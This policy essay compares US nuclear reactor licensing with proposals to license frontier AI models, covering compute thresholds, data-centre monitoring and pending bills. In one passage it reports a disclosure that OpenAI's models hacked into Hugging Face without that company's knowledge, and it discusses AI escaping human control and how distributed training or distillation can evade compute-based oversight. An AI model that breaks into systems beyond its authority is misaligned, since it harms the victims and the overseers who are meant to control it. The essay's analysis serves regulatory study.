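# Licensing AI models like nuclear reactors: how the hazards differ and which licensing functions still work

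## What a reactor licence does, and what an AI licence would have to cover

A nuclear reactor licence is a government's legal permission to build or run a reactor under stated conditions. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants it. Proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow this arrangement. A developer would have to satisfy a public authority before training or releasing one of the most capable models, and the authority would keep supervising the developer afterwards. The proposals concern general-purpose AI models, which developers train on broad data and people can put to many uses the developers never specified. Models at or near the highest capability of their time are called frontier models.

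Reactor licensing serves several functions. It determines who has to apply, requires a review while changes are still inexpensive, and holds the operator to written limits that an inspector can check. Some of these functions may carry over to AI while others do not, so each has to be assessed separately.

### How the United States licenses a power reactor

To license a reactor, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for workers, the public and the environment. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024) describes this legal standard as the basis of all the NRC's reactor licensing. The standard sets no numerical threshold and requires neither certainty nor zero risk, and the NRC decides through its rules and reviews what suffices.

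The adequate-protection standard still applies after the licence is granted. According to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), the NRC can order a company to modify an existing plant (a "backfit") if the change is necessary for adequate protection or if a comparison of its costs and benefits justifies it. Adequate protection is therefore a minimum, and the NRC weighs cost only when it considers improvements beyond that minimum.

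The regulation of a reactor depends on its purpose as well as its physics. Under the Atomic Energy Act, commercial power reactors need a Class 103 licence, while reactors for research or medical therapy need a Class 104 licence. A reactor counts as commercial if, for example, more than half of its annual operating cost goes on producing and selling energy. Congress told the NRC to regulate research reactors only as much as it must to meet its duties.

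In the pre-application phase, as Lutz and White explain, a developer can send the NRC's staff reports on single topics, such as how it will qualify its fuel or which accidents it will analyse, and obtain formal findings to cite later. About six months before the developer files, the staff may read the draft application and point out gaps. When the application arrives, the staff check that it is complete enough to review. If it is, they docket it, which means they enter it in the public record, start the formal review and invite the public to contest it. A challenger first argues the case before the NRC's own administrative judges, who sit as the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. The challenger can then appeal to the commissioners, and possibly to a federal court of appeals.

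Most applicants choose between two routes, named after parts of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under Part 50, the company first obtains a construction permit, for which the NRC examines the site closely but needs only a general description of the reactor. The company normally applies for an operating licence during construction, and it cannot load fuel until it has one. The National Academies reported in 2023 that every plant in the country except units 3 and 4 at Vogtle, in Georgia, got its licence this way. This route lets construction start early, but the NRC may find a problem when the plant is nearly complete and require extensive rebuilding.

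Part 52, which dates from the late 1980s, has the NRC resolve the hard questions earlier. A combined licence authorises both construction and operation, and it lists in advance the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria that the finished plant must meet before fuel is loaded. A vendor can also have a design certified and let later applicants cite the certification, so ten plants of the same design need only one design review. The NRC does not reopen an issue it has settled unless significant new information calls its decision into question.

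The drawback is that the design is fixed early. Builders who later find they need to change it may have to go back to the regulator for approval. The National Academies list major design modifications among the reasons Vogtle ran so late and so far over budget. Licensing is expensive on either route. NRC fees can reach many tens of millions of dollars, and the applicant's own tests, analyses and documents can cost many hundreds of millions.

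Two documents then tie the operator to what the NRC approved. The safety analysis report describes the plant and contains the analysis showing that it is safe. Its core is the design basis, the events the plant has to withstand and the limits it has to stay within. Part 50, the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, uses the term "design bases" for the functions that each structure, system or component has to perform and the values that bound its design. The technical specifications, which are part of the licence, turn the analysis into operating rules.

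An emergency cooling pump shows how the two are connected. The analysis assumes that a pipe breaks and calculates how much water the core would need, and how soon. That flow becomes part of the pump's design basis. The technical specifications then set how many of these pumps must be available while the reactor runs, how often staff must test them, and how long the plant may run with one out of order before it must shut down. An inspector who finds a pump out of order can trace the requirement to the assumed pipe break.

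### A rulebook in the middle of a rewrite

Anyone who cites US reactor licensing as a model in late 2026 needs to specify which version they mean, because Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose the revision and eighteen months, until 23 November 2026, to finish it, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. It also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It pressed the NRC to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, health and the environment, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

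The NRC proposed the largest part of its rewrite on 1 July 2026, in a 553-page package (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC (2026) called it the most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades. It would let some site work begin under a general licence once staff have docketed an application, offer new risk-informed alternatives to the traditional safety analyses, fit emergency planning zones to each design, and lengthen licence renewals. The wider rewrite also covers 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on which changes an operator may make without prior approval.

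The July package is still a proposal. Comments closed on 31 August. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's tracker of 1 September, lists the final rule as planned for 26 February 2027, three months after the President's deadline. In March the NRC still expected to meet that deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By mid-September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was telling Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, that the work would continue "well into next year".

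The NRC has finalised some narrower rules. One, from October 2026, lets commercial applicants reuse evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the military. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that it could bypass independent civilian oversight, and the NRC replied that applicants must still meet every existing requirement (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). Another rule, published on 3 November, streamlines contested hearings and applies to proceedings the agency announces from 3 December (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

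The NRC adopted a third, voluntary route, Part 53, in March 2026 under an earlier instruction from Congress. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, points out that Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment central. This method calculates accident frequencies from the failure rates of components and the ways failures combine. Under Parts 50 and 52, it mostly supplements fixed requirements. Those two parts remain in force and have decades of practice behind them, so they are the better comparison for AI.

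### How a general-purpose AI model is made and used

A language model starts as a very large collection of random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of corrections, the numbers encode a great deal about language, facts, programming and much else. These numbers, called weights or parameters, fit in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model.

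Engineers choose the data, the structure of the network and the amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). They do not specify each resulting ability the way a reactor designer specifies a valve.

After this initial training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. They do this to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses certain requests. Customers also fine-tune models to adapt them to their own work. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals.

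Users also interact with more than the model's weights. A scaffold, or harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a web browser, a program for running code and a hundred tries, a model may complete a task that it would fail in a single reply, even though its weights are the same.

Developers give people access to a model in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows it to log and filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Each holder then decides which filters to run and what further training to do, and the developer has no technical means of recalling the copies.

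An AI licence would therefore have to cover more than the model's weights, because the model's behaviour in use also depends on the filters and monitoring around it, later fine-tuning and the scaffold. Nearly everything that a nuclear power station's safety analysis relies on is on one site, under one licensee, whereas some of the components that affect a model's behaviour may be held by customers or by people the developer doesn't know.

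### Two illustrations

Two invented cases give the comparison some fixed quantities. Neither describes an actual plant or product.

The first is a light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary purified water. It produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the National Academies' figure for large existing plants of this type. About a third of the heat becomes electricity, so the plant supplies roughly 1,000 megawatts to the grid. It is a typical case because all 94 power reactors operating in the United States in 2024 were light-water reactors.

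The second is a model that its developer trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. If 100,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the training would take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. The model's one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, make a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The developer serves the model from its own data centres and updates it every two months. Because a full training run would take longer than that, most updates would have to come from further training of the existing weights.

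### Nine functions and three verdicts

A licensing function is one job that a licence does. The nine below follow the order in which an authority would meet them.

1. Define what needs a licence. Part 50 can do this physically: a reactor is an apparatus "designed or used to sustain nuclear fission in a self-supporting chain reaction". For AI the candidates include the data centre, the model, the developer and the use.
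2. Review before building. The construction permit and the combined licence do this for reactors. The nearest AI equivalent is a decision before a large training run begins.
3. Analyse failures. Somebody has to work out what could go wrong, by what route and with what likelihood.
4. Set limits on consequences. For a reactor these are largely limits on the radiation that people could receive. An AI authority would first need a quantity to limit.
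5. Decide in time. An approval has to come while the applicant still wants it, and a refusal before the thing is in general use.
6. Control the licensee's changes. A plant drifts away from what the NRC approved through repairs, upgrades and new procedures, and a developer's updates do the same to a model.
7. Keep the licensed thing within its approved limits when others alter it. This hardly comes up for reactors, since no customer of a power company can rebuild the core. A customer of an AI developer can fine-tune a model or write a new scaffold for it.
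8. Inspect. The authority checks for itself that the licensee's account matches the facts.
9. Suspend and revoke. Withdrawing permission has to stop the activity, or at least the danger.

Each licensing function has one of three outcomes when applied to an AI model instead of a reactor. It survives if it works much as it does for reactors, so that the authority could keep the procedure although the technical content will differ. It survives in altered form if it works only after redesign, perhaps with a different trigger for the duty, a different kind of evidence or a different party who has to comply. It fails if it no longer does its job.

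A licensing function passes the test only if it achieves its purpose; it isn't enough that an authority could carry out the procedure. For example, an agency could revoke the licence of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, but the copies would keep running. Where a licensing function fails, other measures might still achieve the same purpose, such as security rules, liability law or controls on computing hardware. The result can also depend on how people get access to the model. A function may work for the example model while it stays in its developer's data centres, but fail once someone publishes the file.

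## Why reactor licensing is proposed for AI: the similarities that count

Some comparisons between AI and nuclear technology draw on the history of nuclear weapons and lead to arguments about treaties, deterrence and international inspectors. Others draw on the history of nuclear power and lead to arguments about a domestic agency that decides who may run dangerous equipment and on what terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups. Three concern the early atomic age, strategy between states, and international institutions. Only the fourth, which is relatively new, concerns domestic safety regulation, which includes reactor licensing.

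Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. She is replying to critics, who often reject the whole comparison because the technologies are too unlike each other. Her example is the proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Critics of the proposal pointed out that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, and some researchers then turned to controlling computer chips, which are physical objects. This is a good argument for studying the comparison, but it doesn't support copying the reactor licence, since evidence that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a reason not to copy it.

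### Who argues from the comparison

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) listed licences among the ways a government could enforce safety standards for frontier models. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) set out a licensing process in stages. A developer planning a training run above a set amount of computation would first need an authorisation covering the model's details, its expected capabilities and the security around it. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. Permission to deploy would depend on the results. The proposal is based mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types, but the authorisation before training resembles a reactor's construction permit.

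*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for accident prevention. It proposes that developers build in protections such as isolation from outside networks and barriers against leaks of the model's weights.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, accepts the comparison of AI to nuclear power but rejects the comparison to nuclear weapons. Her 2023 essay for Time, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, objected that talk of extinction rested on hypothetical future systems. She wanted AI to borrow the nuclear industry's safety engineering, in which an operator has to demonstrate safety with evidence, and her case for this did not depend on predictions of extinction. Her objection to hypothetical dangers has since lost some force because of a real incident, though one far less serious than nuclear war. In July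 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, without its knowledge, as the Los Angeles Times recounts in *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

In September 2026, Khanna, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" (Khanna, 2026). Developers would have to be certified as able to contain a model, which would include having a kill switch, and anyone who released an uncertified model would face criminal penalties. Later that month he announced a bill that would also place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

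The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opens his own proposal, *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), with the NRC, but he is much less sure about licences. He wants an agency, preferably with five members, that can investigate, make rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. Licensing defines the NRC's work, but he writes only that the new commission "might have licensing authority. (This is not clear.)" He also doubts that Congress could still make such an agency independent of the president, given recent Supreme Court rulings. Someone can want an agency like the NRC without wanting its licences, so the arguments below have to support licensing itself.

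### Few developers with a great deal of money

Few organisations can afford a reactor, so a regulator can know every operator. Salvador expects the same for frontier AI because developing models with dangerous capabilities takes so much capital. In 2024 the most capable models cost over $100 million to train, and if the trend at the time continued, training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027.

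Advanced AI development was still concentrated in a few companies in 2026. The main House proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said it focused on a "handful of companies" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites Reuters in listing Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models.

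This makes it easier for an authority to define who needs a licence. It also makes inspection affordable, since a fairly small staff could cover every developer. But the similarity applies only to making a model. A second reactor has to be built like the first, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Salvador notes that someone who obtains the weights is in practice as well placed as if they had trained the model. The number of people who can have a frontier model therefore depends on whether its weights stay secret.

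### Rare, large harm that falls on outsiders

Regulators cannot learn reactor safety by waiting for accidents, so they have a strong reason to review a plant before anyone builds it. Other industries did learn from disasters. Salvador cites Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold in 1937 that contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress then required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Mark and Scher add that the Federal Aviation Administration was created in response to a mid-air collision in 1956. They argue that such a reaction may come too late if an AI system escapes human control.

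The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, help with a weapon, or a model evading control.

No disclosed incident had come near that by November 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the laboratories' recent incident reports. The lack of such an incident doesn't by itself defeat the case for prior review, because reactor analysis also covers accidents that have never occurred. But reactor engineers have failure rates for components, and nobody has comparable rates for an AI model. The smaller incidents of 2026 are better evidence for inspection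 and incident reporting than for any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

The next similarity is in who bears the risk. Salvador points out that the risks of AI are spread over whole populations while developers and users collect most of the rewards. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, connects this to limited liability. The law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm their company does to others. If a harm is too large to compensate afterwards, the article argues, the only tool left is to require permission beforehand. Nuclear law partly addresses this problem, typically by making the operator liable, capping the amount and requiring insurance or a government guarantee. Hatz found researchers studying this approach for AI, and Khanna similarly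 calls for mandatory insurance.

A firm may be able to pay for some AI harms but not others. According to the same Common Dreams article, Anthropic was preparing to raise more than $100 billion from the public at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company of that size could pay for $1 billion of damage, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The argument is strong for losses hundreds of times larger, and for deaths, which no payment reverses. In those cases it supports prior review and limits on consequences, and it suggests requiring proof of insurance for a licence.

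### Expertise, shared reputation and national security

The people who design and run a reactor hold much of the knowledge about it, so licensing requires the applicant to prove its case. Congress did not need to understand reactor physics, because it created an agency, the NRC, that would. AI companies have a similar advantage in knowledge. In 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, used that advantage to argue against regulation, saying that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. The same argument would have ruled out creating the NRC.

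Expertise is concentrated in the companies, which is a reason to inspect them and to put the burden of proof on the developer. This concentration also means the agency may depend on the companies to understand them, so several works in Hatz's review call for deep technical knowledge inside the regulator. Hiring experts cannot give the regulator all the knowledge it would want, because even AI developers cannot always explain their own models' abilities.

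A serious accident at one reactor can turn the public against all of them, which gives operators a reason to care about their competitors' safety. The nuclear industry built a system of peer review on that motive. AI companies faced a similar industry-wide political reaction in 2026. After the Hugging Face intrusion and a public warning from Anthropic's chief executive, lawmakers quoted by the Los Angeles Times demanded liability, criminal penalties and emergency legislation for the whole industry. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

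There is less evidence that investors blamed other companies for one company's failure, given the price at which Anthropic hoped to sell its shares that autumn. President Trump still relied on the companies' self-interest when he said in September that "they're really going to be policing each other". Shared blame may make developers more willing to accept inspection and report incidents, but it seems too weak to replace an inspector.

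The last similarity, the security interests of states, was the clearest in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how the controls forced the company to withdraw public access. Four members of Congress from both parties then asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

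The government had already pulled a model from the market without any licensing law. A licence could meet the letter's requests for criteria that a developer knows in advance and a decision with stated reasons. National security is also a reason to make strict protection of the weights a licence condition. Salvador wants that protection in place before training starts, because a foreign state could steal a model before its developer releases it.

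People can just as easily cite security to argue against regulation. Johnson's main objection to emergency legislation was that the United States would "lose the race to China". Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies have led AI. Hatz lists this among the differences that limit how much of reactor regulation can transfer to AI.

### Two objections

Many people think the NRC made reactors so slow and expensive to approve that it stalled nuclear power, and that an AI version would do the same to a more important technology. According to Executive Order 14300, which set off the current rewrite of the NRC's rules, 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 were eventually completed, while only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Broadband Breakfast's *Latta-Backed Bills Would Speed Nuclear Reactor Construction* reports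 on a hearing at which House Republicans backed six bills to clear what they see as bottlenecks. Democrats there complained that the administration had eroded oversight and caused the NRC to lose staff.

The objection is partly right, because a reactor licence is expensive and delays add to the expense even when nothing goes wrong. But the count of reactors doesn't show how much effect the regulator had, since other things also changed after 1978, such as growth in electricity demand, which slowed, and the cost of borrowing. The design changes that helped to delay Vogtle point to a problem with change control more than with licences in general. That problem should worry anyone designing a licence for AI models that change every two months.

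Some AI proposals are designed to avoid the NRC's reputation for caution. Sunstein suggests that his commission should generally have to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules. The FRONTIER Act goes further by accepting a developer's precautions if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A benefit test addresses the concern about overregulation, but it allows a sufficiently useful model to carry a risk that the NRC's adequate-protection standard would rule out.

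In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha and colleagues raise the other objection, that licensing may not be feasible. They argue that lawyers propose rules that are technically impossible, while computer scientists propose rules that are institutionally or legally impossible. They also warn that a proposal can fail to address the harm that motivated it.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about the legal questions. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, and that even if it did, courts would probably allow a properly designed approval process. They expect that Congress would have to pass a new law, because agencies cannot claim so large a power under existing laws. They worry most that ordinary rulemaking will be too slow.

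The FRONTIER Act's timetable shows why. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, and the largest developers could then have a year after the first auditor was licensed before they had to hire one. In that time, about a year and a half in total, the developer in the example would have issued about nine updates.

### Where US law stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026 the United States had no federal licence for training or releasing an AI model. In a June executive order, the president had asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had also signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and non-binding, so a company that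 breaks it commits no offence and loses no permission.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make some of this compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The bill would license auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it access to their records, staff and systems. The auditor would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months, and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Developers would have no licence to revoke, but Crowell & Moring describe a power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order. The bill thus provides for inspection and suspension but does not require approval before training or release.

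Its penalties could reach $1 million a day for a very large developer that refused to hire an auditor or give the auditor access. A developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for companies that have to register only if they spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

A group of senators drafted a proposal closer to a licence. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to Stan's account of Reuters' reporting. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. A power to block resembles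 a licence only if somebody examines every model before release, and the negotiators disagreed about who would run the tests. They had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Trahan has been rewriting the House bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would add audits of work in which AI systems help to build their successors, and would let states keep stricter laws. She had released only an outline by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that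 Obernolte co-wrote an AI bill in the summer and still hoped the House would pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

Other proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and a draft bill from Anthropic that would let a federal judge decide whether to halt a model. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, as hoping for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. A bill would still need the signature of a president who prefers voluntary commitments, or enough votes to override his veto.

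### What the stakes can justify

If a frontier model can do as much harm as a reactor, a government has good reason to want control over such models. But it has reason to choose licensing only if the licensing authority can do its job, and the size of the harm doesn't determine whether it can. Salvador, who favours approval before deployment, lists two unsolved problems: writing requirements that guarantee a model is ready for release, and devising experiments that reliably test each requirement. Without such requirements and tests, an authority could refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or accept the developer's word and give the public an assurance with little behind it, and both mistakes are more serious when the stakes are larger.

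## Choosing what the licence attaches to: the data centre, the model, the developer or the use

A reactor operating licence names a company, a design and a site, and the three stay together for as long as the plant runs. An inspector who visits the site finds the reactor, the people responsible for it and the hazard.

The authority has to decide whether to license the data centre, the model, the developer or the use, because in AI these are usually separate. At the data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Anthropic's customers decide how to use its models, which can run in other buildings after training.

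The choice also affects when the authority can act. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval before training, before the release of weights and before customers get access over the internet. A data-centre licence can apply before training starts, while a licence for uses applies only once a model exists and somebody wants to use it.

### The data centre

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for the argument that governments can regulate AI through its hardware. Developers train their largest models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips wired together. A large cluster is the nearest thing in AI to a reactor site, because it is expensive, hard to hide and dependent on a few suppliers.

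New Carlisle is the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). As of November 2026, its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, slightly more than the example reactor supplies to the grid. Colossus 2 follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

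Epoch AI finds data centres without any legal powers. According to its *Methodology*, staff search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, then check local permits, which diesel generators normally need. About 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its database covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30% to 78%), and sites below 100 megawatts are much harder to find.

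The supply chain for the chips is also concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the items that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He proposes that governments make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. Developers would report large training runs in advance, and data centres would send usage reports to auditors. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is busy with an unreported run, and the auditor can check for this without seeing the work itself.

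Belfield says that his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers got better at training across many sites.

### How the cluster shrinks

To finish the example model's 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer needs about 145,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the cluster draws about 200 megawatts, which is large enough that Epoch would probably find it.

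Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed for the same capability to a third each year. Two years later, a developer can match the example model with 5.6 × 10^25 operations, which about 16,000 chips can perform in 100 days. This cluster draws about 22 megawatts, well below the size at which Epoch's methods are reliable. Newer chips would shrink the cluster further.

The threefold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval means the computation needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. After two years, the developer would need about 44,000 chips at the slowest of these rates and 5,200 at the fastest. The estimate is also based on how well models predict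 text, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls.

Better algorithms help the owners of the largest clusters too, so a cluster licence would still cover the most advanced new models. It would no longer cover new models that only match what the most advanced ones could do two years earlier. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether those older capabilities were already dangerous.

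### Many sites, rented sites and empty sites

Developers have an innocent reason to train across several sites, since one local grid may not supply enough power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites earlier work that found it technically feasible to train a single model across many large data centres. Those sites would all be visible, and an authority could cover them by licensing the training run instead of the building.

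Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. Rahman simulated a developer who splits a run among sites too small to need registration under any existing proposal. The hardware would cost about $31 million to pass 10^25 operations and $3.8 billion to pass 10^26. The more expensive run would also waste most of its computation, producing a model about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in a single cluster, or 4% of what the example developer used. These figures are extrapolated from smaller experiments, but they suggest that splitting a run could seriously undermine a low threshold and is, for now, a poor way to build a frontier model in secret.

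Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection and a registration rule that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers lowering the size below which sites escape monitoring, which would make the regime more intrusive. It also considers asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

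A site licence would bind a data centre's owner, who may rent the computers to other companies. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns, and Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2. The contracts are often secret, and the owner may not know what a customer is training. A customer could also divide its work among data centres with different owners. The authority would need owners to report who their large customers are and how much computing each one uses, much as banks have to identify their account holders.

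A reactor's fuel stays in the plant, but a developer can move the example model's one-terabyte file out of the cluster on the day training ends. Closing the site would stop the next run without affecting the model already trained there. A cluster licence can therefore help the authority learn about a training run and perhaps stop it, but the authority needs something else to control the trained model.

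### The model

Existing laws mostly pick out models by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, and New York and Illinois have followed California, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. These thresholds determine who has to test models, publish safety information or report incidents. None of these laws requires a licence, but a licensing law could use the same threshold.

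A major advantage of basing a licence on compute is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Belfield would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often discover those only after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when bigger training runs drove most progress, a regulator could roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run.

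That relationship has weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when given more computing time on a question, and the other leading developers soon copied the approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that they all count training computation and none attaches a duty to computation used in running a model.

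Developers can also stay below a computation threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Maldonado reports that New York's law at first covered distilled models, but that amendments in March 2026 removed that clause. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends adding the larger model's computation to the smaller model's total. This would work for a company that distils its own models, but it would be difficult to apply to one that collects answers from a competitor's public service, since that company may not know how much computation the competitor used.

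Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty. It typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a threshold that counts only the new computation would miss almost every fine-tuned model.

It is also debatable which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include a failed run that it restarts, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. They also ask about a model that keeps learning while customers use it. *Practical Principles* answers some of these questions by counting repeated work and abandoned branches, because developers could otherwise leave out large parts of a project. An authority could settle such questions by rule, but it would have to keep revising the rule as training methods change.

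A fixed compute threshold also becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations in February 2025, and Epoch projects about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado. Many of them will be far behind the frontier of their time. If the compute needed to match the example model's capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could reproduce it with fewer than 10^26 operations after about a year and a half, and with fewer than 10^25 after about three and a half years.

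Whether the authority should then raise or lower the threshold depends on the danger it is meant to address. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they cover only a few systems, which makes sense if the worry is the unknown abilities of the newest models. If the worry is one particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. A single threshold cannot do both, so a legislature has to specify the danger before it sets the number. The European Commission can amend its threshold and is explicitly allowed to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

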